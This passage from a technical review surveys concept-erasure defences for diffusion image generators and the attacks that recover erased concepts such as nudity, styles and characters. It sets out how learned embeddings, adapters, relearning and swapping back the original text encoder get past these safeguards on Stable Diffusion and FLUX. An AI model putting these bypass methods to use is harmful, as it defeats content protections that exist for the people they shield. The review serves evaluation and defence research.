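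They tried 13 concepts and six erasure methods, and 67 of the 78 combinations had enough successfully suppressed images to test. By their criterion, which requires a clear lead over the random features, the concept came back in 40 of the 67. These were 26 of the 28 combinations for objects and nudity and 14 of the 39 for styles and copyrighted characters or logos. Averaged over the four objects, the rate was 85 percent for ESD-x, 83 percent for UCE and 52 percent for ESD-u. Learned embeddings had also found less in ESD-u than in the other two. Since the two probes have little in common, their agreement makes it more likely that ESD-u really leaves less of the erased concept in the model.

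For styles, the choice of vector mattered more than the erasure method. The 30 features barely restored the styles of Van Gogh, Monet or Kirchner, but adding the average difference between activations with and without the style brought back the brushwork of all three. Failing to restore a style with the sparse features therefore doesn't show that the model has lost it.

A success is no easier to interpret, because the added vector comes from the original model. The vector can make the erased model draw the concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it, so it may supply some of the recovered concept itself. Shi and colleagues leave open how much the erased weights contribute. Concept inversion avoids this problem because the attacker doesn't need the original model, but its example images may also supply some of the concept.

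The detectors also counted some flawed images as recoveries. Some showed cat fur without a cat, and for bicycles erased with ESD or UCE, repeated bicycle frames displaced the person in the prompt. Three people checked a sample of images for cats erased with UCE and found a recognisable cat in the requested scene in 10 of 20, compared with 1 of 20 for the random features.

Shi and colleagues describe the large comparison as exploratory. They chose some settings after seeing test results, reused test scenes, and reported the better of two ways of choosing where to intervene. They then fixed the settings and reran the cat test on new images. The detector found a cat in 7 of 48 images (15 percent), compared with 76 percent earlier, and in none of the 48 images with random features.

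## Erasure methods trained against learned embeddings

A developer can build concept inversion into an erasure method by repeatedly attacking the model and erasing each embedding that brings the concept back. Besides defending the model, this tests how many ways the model can produce the concept. If the next attack fails after two or three rounds, there were probably few ways, or they had something in common that the edit removed. Either conclusion depends on how thoroughly the developer searched for embeddings during both training and testing.

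### Short searches

RACE and AdvUnlearn, two methods from 2024, alternate between searching for adversarial embeddings and erasing them. Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* that both searches estimate the denoising loss from one random pair of noise sample and timestep at a time. AdvUnlearn draws a new pair at every optimisation step, while RACE keeps the same pair for the whole search. Neither method needs example images, because the original model produces the noisy latent by partially sampling with the concept's name as the prompt.

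An embedding optimised on one noise sample can reduce the error on that sample without representing the concept in general. Yin and colleagues measured the effect of the number of samples on ESD models whose training they had stopped early. They ran each search for ten steps and used CLIP to score how well the resulting images matched a description of the concept. The average score was 26.2 when the search used 100 samples in total, 25.0 with ten and 23.8 with one. For Van Gogh's style, however, ten samples did as well as 100.

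The RACE, AdvUnlearn and RECE papers all present their methods as robust. *STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad et al., 2024) tested these three methods and its own against attacks with learned embeddings. The table shows the percentage of images in which a detector or classifier found the target. The last column gives the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) of the models with nudity erased, where lower is better.

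| Model | Nudity, UnlearnDiffAtk | Nudity, learned embedding | Van Gogh, learned embedding | Tench, learned embedding | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.3 | 94.7 | 68.0 | 97.2 | 14.1 |
| RECE | 53.1 | 46.3 | 55.2 | 93.6 | 14.9 |
| RACE | 30.7 | 83.2 | 95.6 | 92.6 | 20.3 |
| AdvUnlearn | 3.4 | 66.3 | 51.8 | 91.0 | 15.8 |
| STEREO | 4.2 | 4.2 | 17.0 | 9.8 | 15.7 |

The results support the claim that the three robust methods, RECE, RACE and AdvUnlearn, remain vulnerable to concept inversion. AdvUnlearn almost completely stopped the typed attack on nudity, but a learned embedding recovered nudity in two thirds of cases. Under concept inversion, all three methods produced the tench nearly as often as the original model did. The Van Gogh figures are harder to interpret because RACE scored well above the original model, so the original model's rate is not an upper limit for the attack.

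Srivatsan and colleagues had an interest in showing that rival methods fail, but other groups also found that these methods fail. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, the attack recovered four groups of concepts from RACE and AdvUnlearn in 74 to 95 percent of images. Yin and colleagues recovered nudity from RACE in 71.1 percent of cases and from AdvUnlearn in 57.8 percent.

### S-GRACE and the attack missing from its average

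Yin and colleagues' own method, S-GRACE, tries to get better embeddings from a single sample. It adds a penalty to the search that keeps the embedding's encoded meaning close to that of the concept's name. It then changes only the text encoder, by minimising

$$\big[1+\text{sim}(\mathcal{T}(c),\mathcal{T}_\theta(v))\big] + \alpha\big[1-\text{sim}(\mathcal{T}(v),\mathcal{T}_\theta(v))\big] + \beta\,\big\|\mathcal{T}(a)-\mathcal{T}_\theta(a)\big\|^2$$

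averaged over the embeddings $v$ and a set of words $a$ to preserve. $\mathcal{T}$ is the original text encoder, $\mathcal{T}_\theta$ the one in training, $c$ the concept's name, and sim the cosine similarity. The first term pushes the encoding of each adversarial embedding away from the concept. The term with $\alpha$ limits how far the encoding moves, so that it ends up at something related. The term with $\beta$ protects words that often occur alongside the concept, which GPT-4 suggests. When Yin and colleagues removed either of the last two terms, the UnlearnDiffAtk attack on nudity never succeeded, but FID rose from 15 to about 90. They point out that a model that can't generate coherent images is trivially robust.

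S-GRACE runs four rounds with eight embeddings each and takes four minutes. For nudity, the attack success rate averaged 8.8 percent over ordinary prompts and three typed attacks, compared with 16.4 percent for AdvUnlearn and 18.0 percent for STEREO. The main results tables contain only typed prompts. Yin and colleagues concede in their conclusion that S-GRACE remains vulnerable to concept inversion, and an appendix reports that this attack succeeded 59.9 percent of the time for nudity, compared with 5.6 percent against STEREO.

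Adding this attack to the average reverses the ranking. S-GRACE's average rises to 19.0 percent, while STEREO's falls to 15.5 percent.

Yin and colleagues attribute the weakness to using one sample, whereas concept inversion uses thousands. The starting point may also matter. S-GRACE begins each search from the concept's name with a random prefix and takes ten small steps, so it mostly searches near the name. Nguyen and colleagues' embeddings from an erased model were far from those that had worked before the erasure, and a search that stays near the name would miss embeddings like these.

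Methods that edit only the text encoder can also be bypassed without learning an embedding. They leave the denoising network unchanged, and the original CLIP encoder is public, so anyone who runs such a model on their own computer can put the original encoder back.

### STEREO: search repeatedly, erase once

STEREO uses much longer searches and separates them from the final erasure. Its procedure has four steps:

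1. It trains a copy of the model away from the concept's name for 200 updates, with a variant of ESD's objective.
2. It runs textual inversion on the result for 3,000 steps, with images of the concept that the original model generated, and obtains an embedding that brings the concept back.
3. It adds the embedding to a list, trains the copy away from it, and searches again.
4. It discards the copy, returns to the original model, and erases everything on the list in a single training run of 200 updates.

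For each kind of concept, the edit changes the same layers as ESD does. The final run also uses anchor prompts, which GPT-4 writes. These anchors contain the target, unlike those of Ablating Concepts. For parachutes, one might be "parachute in the sky". In each update, the frozen original model computes a training target. At the published guidance strength, and leaving out a rescaling of one component of each difference, this is

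$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\varnothing + (\epsilon_a-\epsilon_\varnothing) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(\epsilon_{v_i}-\epsilon_\varnothing)$$

where $\epsilon_\varnothing$ is the prediction without a prompt, $\epsilon_a$ the prediction for an anchor prompt, and $\epsilon_{v_i}$ the prediction for the $i$-th entry on the list. Adding "parachute in the sky" and subtracting "parachute" leaves roughly "sky". The model learns to give this prediction when it receives an entry from the list, chosen at random. Because the formula averages the subtracted terms, a longer list doesn't overpower the anchor.

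Srivatsan and colleagues tested how much each part contributes to the erasure of nudity:

| Model | Concept's name | Learned embedding | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy after one round | 30.5 | 89.5 | 13.4 |
| Copy after all rounds | 0.0 | 54.7 | 50.3 |
| Original model, list erased with ESD's objective | 0.0 | 35.8 | 38.1 |
| Original model, list erased with Ablating Concepts' objective | 1.1 | 86.3 | 19.9 |
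| Original model, list erased with STEREO's objective | 1.1 | 4.2 | 15.7 |

The copy that went through all the rounds is badly damaged, yet the attack still recovered nudity from it more than half the time. Srivatsan and colleagues call this copy highly robust, but it is robust only to typed prompts. The result is also evidence against the view that damage alone makes a model resist concept inversion.

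The last three models all learned from the same list of embeddings, but their rates range from 4.2 to 86.3 percent. The training objective therefore determines whether erasing the embeddings known to bring a concept back also blocks the ones that nobody has found yet.

### Counting the routes

Srivatsan and colleagues varied the number of learned embeddings on the list. With only the word "nudity" on the list, the attack succeeded in 46.3 percent of cases. Adding one embedding lowered this to 8.4 percent, and adding a second lowered it to 4.2 percent. The attack succeeded against ESD in 86.3 percent of cases, so about half of STEREO's improvement over ESD comes from the new objective and half from the embeddings. Each embedding also made the images slightly worse, raising FID from 11.6 to 13.1 and then to 15.7.

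These figures suggest that nudity had very few independent routes. Nguyen and colleagues also used STEREO's final stage, on five other concepts, and the attack failed only after they had erased a third embedding. The difference between the two results may be smaller than it looks, because STEREO's list includes the concept's name as well as the two embeddings. But the two experiments also used different concepts and different methods of collecting embeddings.

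Another experiment by Nguyen and colleagues gives reason not to take any such count literally. They calculated a single vector whose keys and values were as close as possible to those of all three embeddings, and erased only that vector with Ablating Concepts. All three embeddings stopped producing the concept, but the model had no protection against a new search, whether by concept inversion or by typed attack. An edit can therefore block every embedding the developer knows without blocking the rest of the region they came from.

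Their sample images from repeated rounds also suggest that there are more than three routes to a concept. When they erased with Ablating Concepts and searched again, embeddings from the first four rounds still carried a lot of information about every concept. By the fifth round, the celebrities had probably gone, but characters such as Mickey Mouse remained recognisable. Yet jointly erasing three embeddings also disabled the later ones. The number three may therefore reflect how much the joint objective generalises rather than how many separate routes exist.

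### What STEREO costs and what it leaves open

Other researchers, including the team that compared seven methods, have confirmed that STEREO withstands learned embeddings much better than earlier methods do. For typed attacks, Srivatsan and colleagues reported that UnlearnDiffAtk recovered nudity in 4.2 percent of cases, but Yin and colleagues measured 31.0 percent, and 29.6 percent for P4D. Yin and colleagues' detector counted any exposed body part, and they used 142 prompts instead of 95, which may explain some of the gap. Within their own tests, though, typed attacks worked about five times as often as learned embeddings. A defence trained against one kind of search can therefore remain weaker against another, even one with fewer possible inputs.

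Papers also disagree about how much STEREO damages other images. Srivatsan and colleagues report an FID of 16.1, averaged over the erasure of nudity, Van Gogh and the tench, against 14.1 for the original model. Nguyen and colleagues reimplemented STEREO and measured 26 to 28, against 17.0 for the original model. Nguyen and colleagues were promoting a competing method, but the seven-method comparison also found that STEREO seriously damaged unrelated objects. FID compares whole collections of images, mostly of everyday scenes, so it can stay low even when a model can no longer generate particular objects.

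STEREO's developers acknowledge that it may struggle to erase several concepts at once and that its searches take time. Yin and colleagues list 40 minutes for STEREO, 72 for RACE and 1,170 for AdvUnlearn, but Nguyen and colleagues list 23 minutes for STEREO and 15 each for RACE and AdvUnlearn. Faster hardware is unlikely to explain the 78-fold difference for AdvUnlearn, so the two groups probably trained it for very different lengths of time. Comparisons between defences therefore don't always involve equally well-trained models.

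### SuMa: moving a subspace to a nearby one

Nguyen and colleagues designed SuMa to keep STEREO's robustness without its loss of image quality. They target narrow concepts, such as one celebrity or one breed of dog, which have closely related concepts that the edit must not harm. They believe that STEREO damages the model because it pushes the concept away without specifying where it should move, so SuMa specifies this.

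SuMa repeatedly erases the concept with Ablating Concepts and runs textual inversion for 500 steps. From each search it keeps two embeddings. The final one, $u_j$, produces the target. The one from step 50, $v_j$, produces something more general, such as a robot in place of R2D2. The encoded final embeddings, passed through a layer's key or value matrix, span the target subspace. The early ones span a reference subspace. Let $V$ be the matrix whose columns are the early embeddings' outputs in a given layer. The projection onto the reference subspace is then

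$$P_V = V(V^TV)^{-1}V^T$$

and the main part of the loss is

$$\sum_j \big\|W^{\text{new}}\mathcal{T}(u_j) - P_V\,W^{\text{old}}\mathcal{T}(u_j)\big\|^2$$

summed over the layers. The edited matrix should respond to each target embedding with only that part of the old response that lies in the reference subspace. A similar term keeps the responses to the early embeddings unchanged, and the loss of Ablating Concepts acts on the noise predictions.

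Early embeddings make good destinations because they are close to the final ones, so the weights have to change less. The results are sensitive to the choice of step. Embeddings from step 30 gave similar protection but slightly worse images. Embeddings from step 70 were too close to the target, and the attack recovered between 37 and 83 percent of the concepts, depending on the group.

The table compares attack success rates, in percent, and FID on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The original model's FID was 17.0.

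| Concepts | Original model | STEREO | SuMa | STEREO's FID | SuMa's FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbage truck, golf ball, English springer | 84 | 5 | 12 | 27.3 | 18.3 |
| Three celebrities | 91 | 2 | 9 | 26.3 | 17.9 |
| Van Gogh's style | 86 | 0 | 5 | 28.0 | 17.2 |
| Grumpy Cat, Mickey Mouse, R2D2 | 97 | 3 | 17 | 27.0 | 22.3 |

SuMa is slightly less robust than STEREO but does much less damage, except for the characters, for which its developers trained longer. They count an attack as defeated when it succeeds in fewer than 20 percent of images, and the success rates for the characters are close to that limit. Their attack used different example images from those used in training, so the defence isn't specific to the training images. The same attack code succeeded in at least 74 percent of images from RACE and AdvUnlearn, so a faulty attack probably doesn't explain SuMa's low rates.

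SuMa doesn't work well on nudity. The embedding already represents nudity early in textual inversion, so the method has no more general embedding to use as a destination. Pushing the target subspace away instead limited the attack's success rate on nudity to 12 percent, but raised FID to 22.1.

DUO did better on nudity. It trains the model on pairs of images, one explicit and one that an editing tool has altered to add clothes, so that the model prefers the altered one. Nguyen and colleagues recovered nudity from it in only 7 percent of cases, at an FID of 17.6. DUO doesn't search for embeddings, so a defence can block most routes to a concept without listing them. On narrow concepts, however, the attack succeeded against DUO in 65 to 92 percent of images. Nguyen and colleagues suggest this is because Grumpy Cat and an ordinary cat don't make a clear pair the way a naked and a clothed person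 do.

### PARSE: textual inversion inside the edit

PARSE, the 2026 method by Saha and colleagues, starts from an erase list of vocabulary tokens, which it finds through guidance, and removes their directions from the cross-attention values with a projection:

$$V^{\text{edited}} = P\,V^{\text{original}}, \qquad P = I - EE^T$$

The columns of $E$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions to erase. A learned embedding can't undo the projection as it can undo UCE's edit, because $P$ acts on the output of the value matrix and deletes the chosen directions for every input. The concept can return only through the remaining value directions, the unchanged keys, or the rest of the network.

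Textual inversion searches for those remaining routes. When PARSE skips a direction the search found, the edit may already have closed that route, or the route may run through concepts that PARSE has to retain. In the second case, the route stays open by design.

The published formulas define the retained set as every vocabulary token outside the erase list. That would be tens of thousands of tokens, which would normally span all the values that a layer can produce, so nothing would be left to erase. In practice, the retained set must be much smaller, which fits Saha and colleagues' description of it as nearby concepts. The algorithm also saves each round's model before applying the direction found in that round, so, as printed, it returns a model in which the last embedding found by the search is not erased.

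Saha and colleagues score methods with a measure that combines the attack success rate (ASR) and FID:

$$\text{BEUS} = \frac{2AF}{A+F}, \qquad A = 1-\frac{\text{ASR}}{100}, \qquad F = \frac{1}{1+\log(1+\text{FID})}$$

The logarithm compresses differences in FID. With natural logarithms, a model with an FID of 14 and no successful attacks scores 0.42, and one with an FID of 28 scores 0.37. Doubling FID therefore lowers the score about as much as raising the attack success rate from 0 to 40 percent. Since this rate can be an average over several attacks, a high score doesn't rule out a weakness to learned embeddings, as S-GRACE's average shows.

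### An edit that ignores the prompt

The defences above erase particular inputs and rely on the effect to spread. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors*, chose an edit that involves no prompt. All four had worked on the 2023 attack. They fine-tune a copy of the model on 30 images of the concept with an empty caption, for 1,000 steps. The difference between the new and the old weights is the task vector. They then move the original weights in the opposite direction:

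$$\theta_{\text{erased}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - s\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{old}})$$

The number $s$ sets the strength of the edit. Because the fine-tuning didn't depend on a prompt, the edit was expected to weaken the concept for all inputs, not just prompts that name it.

Pham and colleagues tested this idea on a small generator of handwritten digits whose prompt is eight numbers. They fine-tuned one model to draw other digits when asked for a 0 and applied the task vector edit to another. Given the ordinary label for 0, the two models drew a 0 in 1.4 and 0.4 percent of cases, respectively, and they handled the other digits equally well. Pham and colleagues then tried every point on grids of possible prompts. A grid with five values per dimension has $5^8 = 390{,}625$ points. Some prompts made the fine-tuned model draw a 0 with very high probability, but the edited model's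 highest probability was much lower on every grid.

No attacker can search Stable Diffusion's embedding space this way, but in the small model a grid search covers much more of the space than gradient steps from one starting point. The result is good evidence that the two kinds of edit differ in how much of the input space they cover, though an embedding between the grid points might still bring the 0 back.

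For Stable Diffusion, $s$ is hard to choose. A weak edit blocks the concept when it is prompted by name but not by a learned embedding, while a strong edit degrades other images. Pham and colleagues use a procedure called Diverse Inversion to learn a set of embeddings on the original model. Plain textual inversion for Van Gogh produced embeddings whose cosine similarity to the name clustered around zero, so they force the set to cover five ranges of similarity to the name and keep the embeddings different from one another. The final set contains 100 embeddings.

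They generate an image from each embedding and from the concept's name, and record the highest CLIP similarity between any of these images and the name. A low maximum means that none of the embeddings brings the concept back. In a demonstration on Van Gogh, they increased $s$ until the maximum fell below 0.24. With fewer than five embeddings in the set, a weak edit passed this test, but concept inversion still recovered the style. With a larger set, they needed a stronger edit to pass, and that edit withstood the attack.

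The method uses the embeddings only to set the edit strength and help choose which layers to edit, not in the training loss. This avoids fitting the edit to known embeddings. However, the embeddings come from the original model, and Weng and colleagues found that such embeddings often fail to recover the concept from edited models. They are therefore a weaker test than an attack on the finished model, which Pham and colleagues also ran.

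Across the ten object classes from the 2023 experiments, the concept's name produced the object in 10.8 percent of images from the task vector models. Concept inversion produced it in 0.2 percent of images from those models, compared with 60.1 percent of images from ESD models.

The low rate is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because the attack did worse than typing the name. For churches, the name worked in 12.4 percent of images and the learned embedding in 0.4 percent, so the search missed a better input. A small gap would be unsurprising, because the embedding with the lowest denoising loss need not produce the most recognisable images. The table's figures for the other erasure methods are identical to those from 2023, so they don't show that the new run of the attack was as strong as the old one either. In the later seven-method comparison, learned embeddings recovered objects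 more often than the name did.

Pham and colleagues acknowledge that robustness needs a much larger $s$ than blocking the name does, and that this can harm unrelated images. Leaving some layers unedited reduces the harm, but the best choice of layers varies by concept. They measured utility as the average CLIP similarity for six other concepts, including Picasso's style and Brad Pitt, which is a narrow test. In the seven-method comparison, the edit also made the model noticeably worse at drawing unrelated objects. Pham and colleagues don't know how to erase many concepts without a serious loss of quality.

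### How a weak attack flatters a defence

A low recovery rate can mean that the defence worked or that the attacker gave up early. The number of steps times the learning rate gives an approximate limit on how far each number in the embedding can move:

| Search | Steps | Learning rate | Approximate limit per number |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEREO, in training and testing | 3,000 | 0.005 | 15 |
| 2023 attack, as Xiang and colleagues reran it | 1,000 | 0.005 | 5 |
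| Seven-method comparison | 3,000 | 0.0005 | 1.5 |
| S-GRACE, in training | 10 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| SuMa, in training, as stated | 500 | 0.000002 | 0.001 |

The search limits differ by a factor of 15,000. They matter most when a defence has blocked the region around the starting point, because a short search then ends inside that region. If the concept is still reachable beyond it, the same defence would look robust in one paper and weak in another. When a short search is used to train a defence, it collects embeddings that are easy to erase, and the finished model then fails against a longer attack, as RACE, AdvUnlearn and S-GRACE do.

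Nguyen and colleagues probably didn't use the learning rate they state for SuMa, 0.000002. At that rate, 450 steps could move each of an embedding's 768 numbers by about 0.0009 and the whole vector by about 0.025, but they report distances of 0.64 to 1.05 between the embeddings from step 50 and the final ones. They also started their searches from the word "toy", and a vector that barely moved from there would be unlikely to produce Elon Musk. A misprint or an automatic rescaling of the rate would explain the discrepancy, as might measuring the distances after the text encoder. The discrepancy doesn't cast doubt on the recovery rates in their tests, because the stated rate is for the embeddings SuMa collects itself, and their attack used the public code.

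The best safeguard in these papers against using too weak an attack is to run the same attack on several models. The attack that failed against STEREO succeeded against RACE and AdvUnlearn, so it was at least strong enough to beat defences that stop typed prompts. But the test still favours STEREO, because Srivatsan and colleagues trained it to resist textual inversion with the same number of steps and learning rate, and changed only the example images for testing. An attacker who knows the defence could start from other words, learn several embeddings at once, or combine a learned embedding with typed adversarial tokens. Some typed attacks got through to STEREO in Yin and colleagues' tests, which suggests that these variations are worth trying before anyone treats a low attack success rate as proof that the concept is gone.

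## Evidence from newer architectures and released models

Nearly all the results so far come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022. Newer models with public weights, such as Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Black Forest Labs' FLUX, encode the prompt differently, combine it with the image differently, and predict something other than noise. All three changes affect an attack that learns a single word embedding.

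### One word, several embeddings

Stable Diffusion 1.4 encodes the prompt with one CLIP encoder. Stable Diffusion 3.5 uses two CLIP encoders and T5, a much larger language encoder, and FLUX uses one CLIP encoder and T5. Each word in these newer models therefore has several embeddings, and an attacker has to decide which of them to learn. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, a word's three embeddings have 768, 1,280 and 4,096 entries.

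The choice of encoder matters most in FLUX, where CLIP supplies only one summary vector for the whole prompt, while T5 supplies a vector for every position. A learned CLIP embedding can influence the image only through that summary vector. A learned T5 embedding can change the vectors both before and after its placeholder, because every output of T5's encoder depends on the whole prompt.

A T5 embedding also gives the optimiser more than five times as many numbers to adjust, but each step takes more computation, because the gradient has to pass back through T5 and a denoising network with about 12 billion weights, about 14 times as many as in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Baker (2024), in *BRAT*, observed that research on textual inversion had almost entirely used U-Nets, and that very large text encoders can make the technique difficult with other designs. Baker nevertheless applied it to a transformer-based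 generator, so a transformer architecture doesn't rule it out.

Another difficulty is that learned embeddings are often much longer vectors than those of real words. In *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) found that their length is often above 20, compared with about 0.4 for real words. Each layer of the text encoder adds an update of limited size, which turns a long vector less than a short one. On average, a layer turned ordinary learned embeddings by 21 degrees and embeddings of normal length by 34 degrees. The oversized embedding then dominates the prompt, so a request for a painting of a particular dog in a Santa hat may produce the dog without the hat.

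An attacker who only wants to see the erased concept can accept that, but it makes the embedding harder to use in new scenes. Kim and colleagues analysed CLIP and Gemma, a language model that some generators use as their text encoder. The same effect probably occurs in T5, which also adds limited updates, but they did not test T5.

### Shared attention and a different prediction

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, every cross-attention layer receives the same encoded prompt. The newer models have no separate cross-attention. Their transformer blocks put the queries and keys from the text and the image into joint lists and compute attention over everything at once:

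$$W = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad Q = [\,Q_{\text{text}};\,Q_{\text{image}}\,], \quad K = [\,K_{\text{text}};\,K_{\text{image}}\,]$$

The text vectors therefore take in information from the image and change from block to block. The exact solution to UCE's edit required every edited matrix to receive the same input, so nothing guarantees that a vector solving the edit exactly exists in FLUX. The developer is also at a disadvantage, because an edit fitted to the text encoder's output doesn't directly constrain what later blocks do with the changed text vectors.

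*Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) avoids this problem by editing FLUX's embedding layers instead of its attention blocks. The transformer behind those layers is unchanged, so the concept could return if any input gets past the edited layers.

Flow matching is the smallest obstacle of the three. The noisy latent is a straight mixture of the image's latent $z$ and the noise, $z_s = (1-s)z + s\epsilon$, with $s$ running from 0 to 1, and the network predicts the velocity $\epsilon - z$, the direction from image to noise. If $u_\theta$ is that prediction, concept inversion becomes

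$$v_* = \arg\min_v\;\mathbb{E}\left[\,\|u_\theta(z_s, s, c(v)) - (\epsilon - z)\|^2\,\right]$$

A velocity prediction $u_\theta$ implies the noise prediction $z_s + (1-s)\,u_\theta$. The velocity error is therefore the noise error divided by $1-s$, so the new objective differs from the noise-prediction objective only in how it weights the noise levels.

The same conversion works for erasure. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* excludes ESD from its FLUX experiments as incompatible because it works on predicted noise, but at least three other groups have run versions of ESD on flow-matching models.

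### Erasure often transfers badly

An attack on a newer model is informative only if the erasure worked. *FlowErase-RL* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to erase concepts from FLUX, was motivated by the difficulty of transferring methods designed for Stable Diffusion. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists 22 earlier erasure methods and the models for which their developers published tests or code. Only six methods have tests or code for Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX. STEREO, the strongest defence against learned embeddings in most earlier comparisons, has them only for the first generation of Stable Diffusion, as does AdvUnlearn.

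Li and colleagues adapted several methods to Stable Diffusion 3 and erased six concepts, one at a time. The unedited model left the requested concept out of 31.4 percent of images, and UCE raised this only to 35.1 percent. ESD raised it to 95.8 percent but damaged the model, whose average CLIP score fell from 25.4 to 21.4, and to 14.5 when Van Gogh's style was erased. SalUn reached 92.8 percent without lowering the average CLIP score.

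UCE's failure is consistent with its edit no longer working once the text vectors change between blocks, but Li and colleagues did not test for a cause. They ran all their attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They describe concept inversion in their survey of attacks but did not run it on any model.

### What ReFlux optimises

*Erased, But Not Forgotten* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports the most extensive recovery experiments on FLUX. Its attack, ReFlux, trains a LoRA adapter instead of learning a word embedding. The adapter modifies the query and key projections for text in the 19 blocks where text and image have separate weights. It takes up 3.57 MB, or roughly 900,000 numbers at four bytes each. That is more than 1,000 times as many numbers as in a CLIP embedding and about 220 times as many as in a T5 embedding.

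Training takes 200 steps per concept, and the objective has three parts:

- **Attention:** one term raises the attention that the concept's name receives, with penalties that stop the attention weights from growing without limit. Raising attention alone distorted the images.
- **Velocity:** another term trains the prediction for the concept's name towards $u_\theta(z_s) + \eta\,[u_\theta(z_s,c) - u_\theta(z_s,\varnothing)]$, with $\eta = 3$.
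- **Consistency:** the last term keeps the adapted model close to its previous predictions on a few reference images, to protect the rest of the picture.

The velocity target has the same form as ESD's, with the sign reversed. Jiang and colleagues describe $\theta$ only as "the original parameters", which could mean the erased model before adaptation or the model before erasure. If it means the model before erasure, the attacker would need a copy of that model, and part of the recovered concept would come from it.

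They tested nudity on 109 prompts from the I2P benchmark, and the table gives the percentage of images in which NudeNet detected nudity. EAP, MACE and ConceptPrune are further erasure methods designed for Stable Diffusion, while EraseAnything was designed for FLUX.

| Model | No attack | UnlearnDiffAtk | ReFlux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX | 44.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Ablating Concepts | 32.1 | 85.3 | 87.2 |
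| ESD, weaker version | 21.1 | 76.1 | 86.2 |
| ESD, stronger version | 14.7 | 70.6 | 89.9 |
| EraseAnything | 29.4 | 82.6 | 89.0 |
| EAP | 44.0 | 98.2 | 99.1 |
| MACE | 30.3 | 79.8 | 85.3 |
| ConceptPrune | 10.1 | 64.2 | 72.5 |

In most of these models the concept was only partly erased to begin with, and EAP had not lowered the rate at all. The erasures had even less effect on violence, since a classifier flagged 65.5 percent of the original model's images and between 48.5 and 64.7 percent of the images from the erased models.

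ReFlux changes weights, so its success is weaker evidence than successful concept inversion that the erased model had kept the concept. However, the adapter changes only the text's queries and keys, which determine where attention goes. The value projections, which supply the content that attention passes on, remain those of the erased model, so the adapter is less likely to have taught FLUX the concept from scratch. Jiang and colleagues don't report a test on a concept that FLUX had never learned, which would show how much an adapter of this size can teach.

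The middle column is more relevant to learned embeddings because UnlearnDiffAtk keeps the weights fixed. In Jiang and colleagues' table, this attack succeeds in 64 to 98 percent of cases on the erased models, although they write that attacks designed for Stable Diffusion show little ability to bring concepts back in FLUX. Its main drawbacks on FLUX are that it takes more than 20 minutes per prompt and often produces corrupted images.

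Their explanation fits Ring-A-Bell better than it fits concept inversion. From 50 pairs of prompts, they computed the average direction that separates nudity from its absence and looked up the nearest words. These were synonyms in CLIP's vocabulary but unrelated words such as "matter" and "leader" in T5's. An attack that needs real words near that direction will work poorly, and Ring-A-Bell's basic version did no better than ordinary prompts on most of the erased models. Concept inversion doesn't need a nearby word, so this finding is no reason to expect it to fail.

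ReFlux recovered painting styles less reliably. A classifier ranked Van Gogh first in 4 to 20 percent of the images ReFlux produced from three erased models, and Picasso in 14 to 68 percent. Without the original model's rates for the same prompts, it is hard to tell how much of this weakness comes from the attack rather than from FLUX or the classifier.

### Relearning with the original model as teacher

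Tae, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Score Relearning*, developed an attack that works on both kinds of architecture. It generates images of the concept with the original model, adds noise to them, and trains the erased model's weights $\theta$ towards a target from the original weights $\phi$:

$$f_\theta(z_t,t,c) \leftarrow f_\phi(z_t,t,\varnothing) + \eta\left[f_\phi(z_t,t,c) - f_\phi(z_t,t,\varnothing)\right]$$

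Here $f$ is the noise prediction in Stable Diffusion and the velocity prediction in FLUX. At $\eta = 1$, the erased model learns to copy the original model's response to the concept's name. The average rate of nudity, strictly defined, across six erasure methods rose from 7.6 to 50.5 percent on FLUX and from 8.6 to 40.3 percent on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

Concept inversion is useful as a test because it leaves the erased model's weights unchanged. This attack changes them and also uses the unerased model as a teacher. A model that had lost the concept entirely could learn it again from that teacher, so the results are evidence of how easily someone can reverse an erasure, but little evidence of what the erased weights still contained.

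Tae and colleagues also ran ReFlux and UnlearnDiffAtk on their erased FLUX models. ReFlux raised the average rate only from 7.6 to 11.4 percent, and UnlearnDiffAtk raised it to 15.9 percent, far below the rates that Jiang and colleagues report. Tae and colleagues define nudity more strictly and use different erased models, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a gap this large means that the success of any attack on FLUX depends heavily on each laboratory's choices, as it did for ESD on Stable Diffusion.

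### Aligned text encoders

*TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is a defence that retrains only the text encoders, so that prompts with the concept become hard to distinguish from harmless ones. In tests of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large on three collections of adversarial prompts, it reduced the average attack success rate from 42.8 to 7.5 percent, compared with about 25 percent for each of two other defences. Images matched ordinary prompts slightly less well. The retrained encoders also lowered the attack success rate on all three collections when they were put into FLUX without further training.

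The starting rate of 42.8 percent is less than half the 92.6 percent that the same prompt collections achieved on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Many of these prompts probably already failed on the newer model before any defence was added, which makes the test easier. The test also includes no learned embeddings, and Farashah and colleagues leave attacks that relearn the concept as an open problem.

As with other edits to the text encoder, someone who runs the defended FLUX model can replace the edited text encoder weights with the public originals. For people who can't replace them, the closest evidence comes from AdvUnlearn, which also defends Stable Diffusion 1.4 through its text encoder. AdvUnlearn blocked most typed attacks on nudity but not learned embeddings. Whether TEA has the same weakness is unknown.

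### The missing experiment

There appears to be no published test of concept inversion on an erased version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 or FLUX. Xiang and colleagues say that the weakness TINA+ exposes isn't limited to one architecture, but their probe bypasses the text, so it doesn't test concept inversion.

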